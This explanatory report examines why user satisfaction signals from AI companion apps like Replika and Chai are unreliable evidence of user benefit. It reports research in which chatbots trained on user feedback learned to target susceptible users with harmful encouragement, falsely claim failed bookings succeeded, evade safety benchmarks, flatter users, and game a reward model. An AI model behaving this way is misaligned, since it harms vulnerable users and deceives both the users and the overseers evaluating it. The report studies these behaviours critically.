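# Emotional attachment to AI companions and the reliability of user satisfaction data

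## Companion apps and the data they collect on user satisfaction

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Users choose or design a persona and may talk to it daily for months, and some grow attached. Attachment here means an emotional bond in which the user seeks comfort from the chatbot and feels distress at losing it. It is not a diagnosis. Attached users tend to keep using the app, pay for it and rate it well.

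A companion app can get high ratings whether or not it is good for people, because someone can love an app and open it every night without being any better off. A company can still easily take those ratings as a sign that the app helps people. This matters more than it would for a weather app, because companies also use the data to decide how the chatbot will behave.

### Users and scale

User counts vary widely by source. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai, 2.5 million for Replika and over 660 million for the chatbot XiaoIce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that Replika's maker claimed more than 40 million users in 2025, sixteen times De Freitas's figure. The most likely explanation is that the company counts everyone who ever signed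 up.

Most sources from 2026 give Character.AI a little over 20 million monthly users. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the first state action against an AI chatbot according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, takes this number from a statistics website. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing California's attorney general, that the sale of the platform in the company's bankruptcy that autumn covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. This count is firmer, though many of the accounts may be dormant.

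Figures for time spent are even less reliable. The Kentucky complaint cites a press report of more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month in 2025. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, gives an average of 75 minutes per user per day, but the origin of that figure is unclear. Two billion minutes a month across 20 million monthly users is less than four minutes per user per day. The two figures can both be correct only if the 75 minutes is an average for the roughly 900,000 people who use the app on a given day, and most of the other monthly users barely use it.

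Survey estimates of how many people use companion apps depend on the question asked. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of US adults had tried one and 8% called themselves frequent users. In the British survey behind *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% had tried one. The figure usually cited for US teenagers is 72%, from a 2025 survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. A TechCrunch report reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok’s companions …* pointed out that this survey's definition of a companion could also include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them for personal conversation.

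Most people who treat an AI as a companion use a general assistant. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of 467 US and UK adults who talk to AI socially, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults online have social or emotional interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The share looks small in company data. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", meaning that the user wanted things like emotional support, advice or company. The problem of interpreting satisfaction data therefore extends to thumbs-up ratings on general assistants.

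### How attachment forms

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, explains these bonds with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe infants and their caregivers. Attachment has four established markers. People try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. De Freitas finds all four among users of companion apps, though the evidence for the last is weakest.

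AI companions are constantly available. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, for minutes to hours, and some kept it open while they worked. The chatbot also answers what the user has just said, seems to understand, expresses approval, and does not appear to judge. De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other people as targets of attachment, and in this comparison only AI companions strongly combine all of these qualities.

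Self-disclosure then deepens the bond. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) cite a longitudinal study in which users' trust and disclosure grew together. They add that a chatbot with memory adapts to what users tell it, so by the five-hundredth conversation, the earlier ones have helped shape it. A rival app would have to start without that history. In the Elon survey, 39% of social users said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people.

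Finally, some companion chatbots seem to need care in return. Claire Boine, a law researcher, says in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* that Replika sent her the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after she downloaded it. De Freitas argues that such messages engage a second psychological system, the one that moves people to look after others. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need her. In a study of Reddit posts, some Replika users felt guilty that they could not give the chatbot the attention it seemed to want. Usage logs don't show whether a person returned out of guilt or for pleasure.

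The strength of the bond seems to depend on the product. Replika users in one study felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users placed the assistant below every human relationship. Still, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 36% of the social users it surveyed felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Attachment can also become emotional dependence, in which a person relies on the chatbot for emotional support so much that going without it is hard. Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires, and they disagree about whether "addiction" is a better word for the extreme cases.

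### The signals and who produces them

A satisfaction signal is any data that a company treats as a sign that users are pleased. Some signals are opinions that users volunteer, while others measure engagement, or how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or sessions.

| Signal | What it records | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | A verdict on the whole app | Users who choose to rate it |
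| Written review | The reasons behind a verdict | Users with enough to say to write it down |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one reply | Users who stop mid-conversation to press the button |
| Regenerated reply | A request for another version, which suggests that the first one disappointed | Users who want a particular kind of answer |
| Conversation length | Messages or minutes in a session | Everyone, in proportion to use |
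| Return visits | Whether the user came back, and when | Everyone, until they leave |
| Subscription | Willingness to pay | The paying minority |

Volunteered opinions suffer from a selection effect because people who rate, review or answer a survey differ from those who do not. Subscription data has the same problem to a greater degree. By 杨's figures, about 139,000 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users paid, or less than 1%. Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users, so people who want a romance are probably overrepresented among its subscribers.

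Logs cover all users but contain more data from those who use a platform more often. *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that, of people who had ever tried a companion platform, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, 15.6% used one about once a week, 20.8% several times a week and 7.6% daily. If "several times a week" means three days and the remaining quarter used one on one day a month, daily users account for roughly 39% of all days of use. Together, daily users and those who use a platform several times a week make up 28% of users and about 84% of the days. If they also have longer sessions, their share of the messages is even larger.

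None of these signals measures well-being, which is how a person's life is going apart from their opinion of the product. Researchers measure well-being by asking about life satisfaction, loneliness or time with other people. Companies sometimes hold relevant information. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that Character.AI stores every exchange, and Constantin reports that the company also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. A company could in principle check its ratings against such records.

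### Business decisions and training

The first use of the data is commercial. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI collects chat content, declared ages and session metrics for product analytics, personalisation and monetisation. Product teams commonly track retention (the share of users still active a given number of days after they started) and try to reduce churn (the loss of users). To choose between designs, they run A/B tests, in which they give two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the groups' signals.

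Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot, and only version B tells returning users that it missed them. After thirty days, 22% of the B group are still active, against 20% of the A group, and the company releases B to everyone. If the groups are large enough, the test supports the conclusion that B raises retention. It doesn't show that B is better for users, because the additional users may have stayed out of guilt or because the message comforted them.

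De Freitas argues that companion apps have an incentive to favour B in either case, since they typically make their money from engagement. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) closely examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found game-like features and substantial use of dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests. However, engagement is not always profitable, because every reply uses computing power. 杨 reports from the bankruptcy filings that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of 2026. A company in that position might stop trying to maximise the time users spend on the app and concentrate on those most likely to subscribe, but this would hardly make its data more representative.

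Companies can also train the chatbot itself on the data. A company can train a reward model to predict how well users will receive a reply, then use its scores to train the chatbot or choose among candidate replies. Chai has built a reward model from its own users' reactions. If users respond well to agreement, agreement earns high scores, and the chatbot can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In a letter to AI companies on the Iowa Attorney General's website, state attorneys general class sycophantic output as a dark pattern. Training on reactions can also produce ways of pleasing people that no designer intended or noticed, whereas an A/B test can only choose between versions that somebody thought of.

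A companion app and its AI models can outlast the company that built them. In December 2026, a newly formed firm won the auction for Character.AI's consumer platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

### Five claims and a rival reading

The case against trusting satisfaction data from companion apps comes down to five claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

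1. Attachment raises the signals. Attached users visit more, talk longer, pay more readily and rate more generously. The causation could also run the other way: a survey of chatbot users that Fabes and colleagues cite found that frequent use goes with attachment, but a single survey cannot tell which came first.
2. Attachment can do this without a matching benefit. Habit, guilt or fear of loss would bring a person back just as comfort would. In that same survey, attachment went with higher subjective well-being and also with a less clear sense of self, so benefit and cost may arrive together.
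3. Users whom the app harms under-report the harm. They may not notice it, or may blame something else in their lives. Some will simply have left, and people who have left do not press buttons.
4. Attached users supply a disproportionate share of the data. The British figures make this plausible, but they concern heavy users, and a heavy user may only be bored.
5. A company that optimises on the data strengthens the attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 grew steadily more relationship-seeking. That is what one would expect if the claim were true, though developers may have wanted warmer models for other reasons.

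The argument still holds if some of these claims are false. If attachment raises ratings without a matching benefit, the ratings are weak evidence of benefit, even if harmed users report harm accurately. The loop, in which each round of optimisation makes the next round of data less trustworthy, also depends on the last claim.

A simpler explanation is that people return because the product helps them, and there is real evidence for this. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, assigned people who had never used a companion to use one for three weeks and compared them with a group who used word-puzzle apps. Her interim results, as of May 2025, showed "a neutral to quite-positive impact" on social health.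 Users also generally understand what they are talking to. Jaime Banks interviewed people who were losing their companions when the app Soulmate shut down in 2023, and found that they knew the chatbot was not a person.

On this reading, attachment does not distort satisfaction data. People also grow attached to a good therapist and keep their appointments, and nobody takes that as a sign that something is wrong. De Freitas holds that attachment to an AI companion can be beneficial, and objects only to designs that destabilise the attachment or exploit the user's wish to give care.

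The two readings may be compatible, because they may describe different periods of time. In the loneliness experiments, each session brought relief over a week of daily use, but the relief did not build up. A user could therefore have good reason to give every nightly conversation five stars for a year and still be as lonely as when she started, or lonelier if the conversations replaced friends. Another trial found that daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

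Ratings and return visits cannot show whether people return to a companion app because it helps them or because they are attached to it, since both measures would be high in either case. Tracking well-being after a change to the app raises retention could distinguish the two explanations. If people return because the app helps, the version that retains more of them should also leave them better off months later. If they return out of attachment, retention can rise while well-being stays flat or falls.

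## Training on users' reactions: the Chai app and a simulation

Chai carried out the first half of such a test in early 2023. It trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to choose its chatbots' replies, and retention rose by almost a third. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a now outdated model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The experiment is still useful because it compared several satisfaction signals on one companion app, with real users and random assignment.

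### How a reaction becomes a reward

Companies often train reward models on the judgments of paid annotators, who compare replies and mark the better one. Irvine and colleagues thought this was slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could tell which replies were engaging, so they labeled replies by what users did. Under the continuation label, a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after it (K was 2 in the main tests), and the last replies before the user stops get a 0. Under the no-regeneration label, a reply gets a 1 unless the user pressed the button for another version. Under the star label, a reply gets a 1 if the user's rating, out of four stars, meets a set minimum.

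The reward model learns to predict the label:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the chatbot's latest reply, $u_{1:i}$ the user's messages so far, $r_{1:i-1}$ the earlier replies and $y_i$ the label. The result is the estimated probability that the reply is "engaging". The reward model was small, a version of GPT-2 with as few as 124 million parameters, and its later form used only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words. Whether the user has friends, or how she felt last month, could affect the score only if it came up in those words.

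At each turn the chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. Chai mostly used four drafts. Increasing this to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it quadrupled the computation and made users wait longer.

In an invented example, a user writes that she has quarrelled with her sister. The chatbot drafts four replies: an offer of sympathy, a question about what the sister said, a suggestion to ring her tonight, and a claim that nobody understands the user the way the chatbot does. The reward model scores them 0.71, 0.78, 0.64 and 0.83, so the app sends the last. The user writes back twice and does not ask for a different version, so the app logs the reply with a 1, and the next reward model will score similar replies a little higher. If the app had instead sent the suggestion to ring her sister, and the user had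 left the chat to do so, the log would show an abandoned conversation and the reply would get a 0.

Real reward models might not score the fourth reply highest. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what kinds of reply their models scored highly. The example only shows that a reply that bored the user gets the same label as one that sent her off to do something better.

In the published experiments, Chai trained the reward models on existing logs and used them to filter the output of an unchanged chatbot, so there was no feedback loop here either. Chai planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward models in turn on new conversations later.

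### What the A/B tests found

For thirty days, Chai compared three reward models with a baseline that used none. Each version had its own group of new users. The table shows changes relative to the baseline.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
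| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of baseline users were still active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring the share to about 13%. According to Chai Research's blog, users counted as active if they sent at least one message that day.

The model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. The blog post calls retention the company's "north star metric" and conversation length an easier-to-measure approximation of it. Irvine and colleagues normally tested retention only for models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. One model raised retention by about a quarter but lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, so it would probably not have passed that screen. If one engagement measure is such a poor guide to another, there is little reason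 to expect either to be a good guide to well-being, which is much further removed from both.

The continuation label probably rewards whatever keeps a session going, such as a question or an unresolved plot, and a user can answer a question without wanting to come back the next day. Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to the reply. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. Non-paying users could send only 70 messages a day, and the data show a visible spike at 70. If a user hit that limit in the middle of a story, the last replies she read would presumably have been labeled 0.

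Very long conversations create a different problem. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. Irvine and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from their average because a distribution with such a long tail has no stable mean. This is statistically sound, but it excludes the conversations where one would first look for emotional dependence. As far as the paper describes it, the training data had no such cut-off and contained one row for every reply. Since only the last couple of replies in a conversation are labelled 0, a conversation of 1,000 messages would supply almost 500 examples of "engaging" replies and only two labelled 0.

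Regeneration is a more specific judgment, because the user has read this reply and wants a different one. Chai's blog post reports 14 million regenerations a day, a fifth of all replies, compared with 700,000 star ratings. A model trained on this label to avoid disappointing replies brought more users back, which is the paper's best evidence for the simple explanation that people return because the product is good. But all three models cut regeneration by about the same amount, so fewer disappointments cannot explain why their retention gains differed so much. A user may also regenerate a reply because the companion didn't take her side, so fewer regenerations don't necessarily mean better replies. The combined label had the best result, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the no-regeneration label, so the test does not establish that adding continuation helped.

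Star ratings were the weakest signal in the tests. Users gave 84.3% of rated replies the top score of four stars and only 1.6% a single star. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.24% (± 2.47), which is indistinguishable from no effect. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%. The skew in the ratings does not fully explain this difference, because the labels that worked better were even more skewed, with 98.4% of ratings at two stars or more. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out top-rated ones. Perhaps the choice between three and four stars depends more on how generous the user is than on the reply.

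The selection effect is also strong here. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies and, by the blog's figures, received ratings on about 1%, so users seem to have left most requests unanswered. Still, Irvine and colleagues reported only conversation length for the star models. The no-regeneration model looked unimpressive on that measure too, and the star models might have done better on retention.

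Chai measured neither attachment nor well-being in any of these tests. Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return more often. That is plausible, but users can also return out of guilt or habit. The researchers set out to build an entertaining chatbot and did not claim to have improved anyone's life. Many people use Chai to write interactive fiction, and measuring how much people read is a defensible way to judge fiction.

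### A simulation with a few susceptible users

Chai's logs don't record which replies harmed anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, avoids this problem by using simulated users. The researchers could decide in advance which users would reward a harmful reply, then test whether training led the model to identify them.

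The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a user and a problem. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's reply. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down. They used these to update the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from individual good or bad examples rather than from pairs of replies. Then they repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

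In the four settings, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, asked it to book something, asked it whether to try something risky, or discussed politics with it. When all the users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged destructive habits that users already wanted to indulge. The booking chatbot claimed success after its booking tool had failed, which users could not see. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and the political chatbot agreed with users however extreme their views were.

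Realistically, not every user would reward a therapist for endorsing a harmful wish, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy chatbot's simulated users into two groups. Most were independent people who gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority gave good ratings when the chatbot endorsed a harmful wish. The researchers asked Claude to write this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

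The chatbot earns the highest total reward by telling the two groups apart and treating them differently, because giving everyone sound advice earns poor ratings from the 2% and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns poor ratings from the 98%. It told them apart using clues in the users' background, and still did so when the researchers no longer described the susceptible users as gullible. In a real company, average ratings would rise throughout training, and an employee who tried the product would probably see nothing wrong.

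Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, the behaviour decreased only slightly in the therapy setting. The model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did improve, which made it look safer than it was. These tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour when 2% of users were susceptible. The trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

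The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, though no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

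When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as being good for the user. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, even one as large as 27 billion parameters.

The simulation shows that if some users reward replies that harm them, and something in the conversation identifies these users, training on ratings can produce a chatbot that targets them. It can't show how many such users exist, or that dependent users rate this way, because the researchers wrote that behavior into the simulation. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of such users, and that it is hard to believe no such minority exists. That is a good argument that the risk is real, but a company would need data from its own users to learn how large the risk is.

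The simulation also could not show how users change over time. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so no simulated user could grow attached over months, regret a rating, or quit. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce much of an effect. They did not repeat the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Instead, they cite a 2024 study in which training on human approval taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the evaluators were not attached to the models they evaluated.

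### Training on real conversations in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since run live tests on users, though without measuring harm to them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI assistant's messages would receive a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers then trained the assistant on the predicted hearts along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared two strengths of the heart reward in an A/B test.

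The weaker version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the stronger one by 28%. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. That gain came from a change in the assistant's general tone, which became more cheerful. The stronger version's score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the weaker version. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Attached users may have been responsible for this, or people may use hearts more in emotional conversations.

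The assistant also began to say goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said farewell at every turn. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a chat, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. Chai's continuation label instead penalises letting the user go, because it gives a 0 to the last replies before the user leaves. Hearts and continued conversation are both taken as signs of satisfaction, but they reward opposite behaviour at the end of a chat because of when users react, regardless of what is good for them.

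Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are closer to a companion app. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The stated goal was engagement, which the paper splits into breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much those users engage). Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved on the baseline in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

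Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to raise its score in ways that did not make users more engaged. Nie and colleagues now treat such a high score as a warning and aim for about 60%. This protects the company from a chatbot that only appears to be engaging, but does not protect users from one that is engaging and bad for them.

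Nie and colleagues also decided against training the characters directly on predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat. They found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and they connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict them well based on the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. They still used both predictions to rank candidate replies for the training data, and based the main reward on paid annotators' preferences. But the annotators were choosing the more engaging reply, so the training still aimed at engagement.

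Users' written replies may be more informative than the buttons they press. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users tried again and indicated what they wanted changed, while only 1.25% expressed praise. In the first of two methods, a Llama model rewrites its reply using the user's comment and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a model summarises each user's history as a "persona", and a reward model scores replies by how well they suit that person. In a small study, human judges preferred the two resulting models to the original model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

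Two of the supporting experiments matter for companion apps. In one, the first method gained 23.4 percentage points on the main test with a filter for poor-quality feedback, but only 2.5 without it. In the other, conversations from 1,268 people made better training data than the same amount from ten heavy users, so companies have reason to worry about relying on their most devoted customers even if they care only about quality.

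A company can at least learn from a written complaint what the user objected to. But written feedback doesn't solve the problem Williams and colleagues found, since users can also ask for agreement in writing, and a persona drawn from a user's history could help a model identify who is susceptible. Jin and colleagues did not test for this. They used a fixed set of old conversations and never released the model to the people it had learned from, so they could not have observed how it affected those people.

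### Chai since 2023

Chai later trained the chatbot itself. According to Chai Research's website, in May 2023 it began to optimise its model "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". A month later it had a reward model trained on 100 million signals. The company credits newer training methods with engagement gains of 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. In November 2025 it began training larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it reports that both rose by 25% the next month. These figures are the company's own, and it gives no margins of error or description of the tests, but its stated goals leave little doubt that it was trying to increase engagement and revenue.

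Chai has since begun to mention well-being in its public statements. In a press release, PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), founder William Beauchamp says the latest version of the app is the safest so far, and the company describes a safety system meant both to delight customers and to protect their long-term well-being. The release reports revenue of over $100 million a year but gives no figures on well-being.

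Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages between July and September 2025, and that it had the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on trust and safety. Chai has since told the regulator that it redirects messages linked to certain harms as users send them. It also said its internal safety metrics track how often users talk about prohibited topics and how often its models produce pornography. These metrics would not detect a user becoming lonelier through months of permitted conversation.

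## Replika: users' testimony and the 2023 update

Chai's metrics don't measure how its users' lives are going. Replika users have described their lives to researchers at length, and much of what they report is favourable. After Luka, the company behind Replika, changed users' companions without warning in February 2023, people began writing on Replika forums about their chatbots as if the chatbots had died, even though they still replied.

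### What student users reported

The best-known favourable evidence is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, emailed randomly chosen users in late 2021 and paid respondents $20 for a 40-to-60-minute questionnaire. Students completed standard scales of loneliness and perceived social support, and could answer 13 open questions about their lives and what Replika had done for them.

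About half of the students described Replika as a friend who was always available, did not judge them, or was good to talk to. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% reported changes in how they lived, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. Thirty students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. But 37% reported no benefit, although everyone in the sample had used the app for over a month.

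Ninety per cent of the students counted as lonely on the scale (compared with 53% of US students in earlier research), and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also perceived medium or high social support. Maples and colleagues could not tell whether the loneliness came before the app. It probably did for some users, since 14 of the 59 Replika users in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* said they had started using it to relieve loneliness.

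Maples and colleagues also asked students how Replika had affected their relationships with people. Excluding the thirty who had credited it with preventing suicide, 23% said it had stimulated these relationships, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither.

### Who was missing from the survey

Students had to be at least 18 and to have used Replika for more than a month to take part in the survey. This excluded anyone who quit within weeks, whether they were bored or upset. The survey also could not reach anyone who had turned to Replika during a suicidal crisis and then died.

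The thirty students volunteered their accounts of suicide prevention, so the researchers' questions are unlikely to have suggested the answer. But because the accounts were volunteered, nobody knows how many of the 1,006 students had been suicidal, or how many would have said, if asked, that Replika made things worse. The app at that time also gave crisis hotlines to users who mentioned suicide, and the hotlines may explain part of the reported benefit.

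In a letter that the journal published in November 2025, Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz objected that the study by Maples and colleagues left out how Luka marketed Replika and how people used it. The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a combative blog post from the critics' side, quotes the letter's claim that many people choose Replika specifically for romantic and sexual companionship. If so, the findings may not hold for lonely students in general, or for users of ordinary chatbots. In SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a notice from a University of Vermont research group, Zimmerman says that accepting Replika's account of itself seriously weakens the study.

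Maples and colleagues replied that later marketing cannot show who used the app in 2021. This is a fair point, since they also report that Replika was not programmed to initiate intimate relationships at the time. But two of their respondents complained about its sexual conversations. Maples and colleagues also did not address people who had stopped using the app in their reply, which The Luddite reproduces.

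The critics also raised a conflict of interest, because 404 Media had reported that Maples runs Atypical AI, an educational AI company. Maples answered that she founded it in 2023 and that it has no financial connection to the research. A Stanford institute funded the study, according to its *Author Correction* (2024). The selection effect is the more serious problem, because it would exist no matter who ran the survey.

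Luka has since used the students' testimony to attract customers. The Luddite reproduces a screen for new users on which Luka credits Stanford University with finding "stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement". Luka thus claims that displacement did not occur, although among the minority of students who reported any effect, reports of stimulation outnumbered reports of displacement by only three to one. Technology ethics groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika's marketing in January 2025 (Chow, 2025, *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*). According to The Luddite, the complaint covers this use of the study.

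Other users were describing harm well before the update. Laestadius and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied Reddit accounts of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. They found that this dependence differed from other reliance on technology because users took on a role, feeling that they had to look after Replika's own needs and emotions. In a survey like the students', such a user could truthfully report daily use and strong support, and the burden would be recorded only if the survey included a question about it.

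*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) dismisses such studies of dependence as anecdotal. It points out that people with existing mental health problems may be more likely to use companion apps, and that researchers cannot distinguish this from harm caused by the app using Reddit posts alone. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the thirty students. Both groups described their own lives sincerely, as far as anyone can tell, but their accounts cannot establish what would have happened without Replika.

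### The February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, in every country. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

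Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Startup Daily described a Reddit post, apparently from Replika's team, indicating that the feature would not return. A moderator of the unofficial forum acknowledged users' grief, anger and despair in a post that linked to suicide-prevention resources. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial* reported that users described the sexual relationships they had lost as mental health lifelines. The thirty students made similar claims, but these users were describing a source of support that a company had just altered.

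De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, and it did not rise after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

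Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty-five explicitly mentioned sadness, and 40 connected it with the complete loss of the companion. Posts classed as joyful also increased, so a company that relied on automatic mood scores would have recorded more joy during the crisis. These posts were mainly jokes, irony, fond memories and tips for getting round the filter.

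The larger version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 covers 54,861 posts and, according to Ru (2026) in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, seven surveys with 1,452 participants. It also adds ChatGPT forums around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when many users protested against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article on Harvard's news site, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. In the 2024 version, about a quarter of Replika posts were negative before the update, so the size of the increase depends on how researchers classify posts.

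About 20% of Replika posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health. De Freitas told Boles that this measures language, not illness. He also said that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that he expects the average person to react less strongly. The 3,784 people in the first analysis are about 0.15% of Replika's active users by De Freitas's count, and nobody knows how many of the others felt grief, indifference or relief.

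### A lost companion or a lost feature

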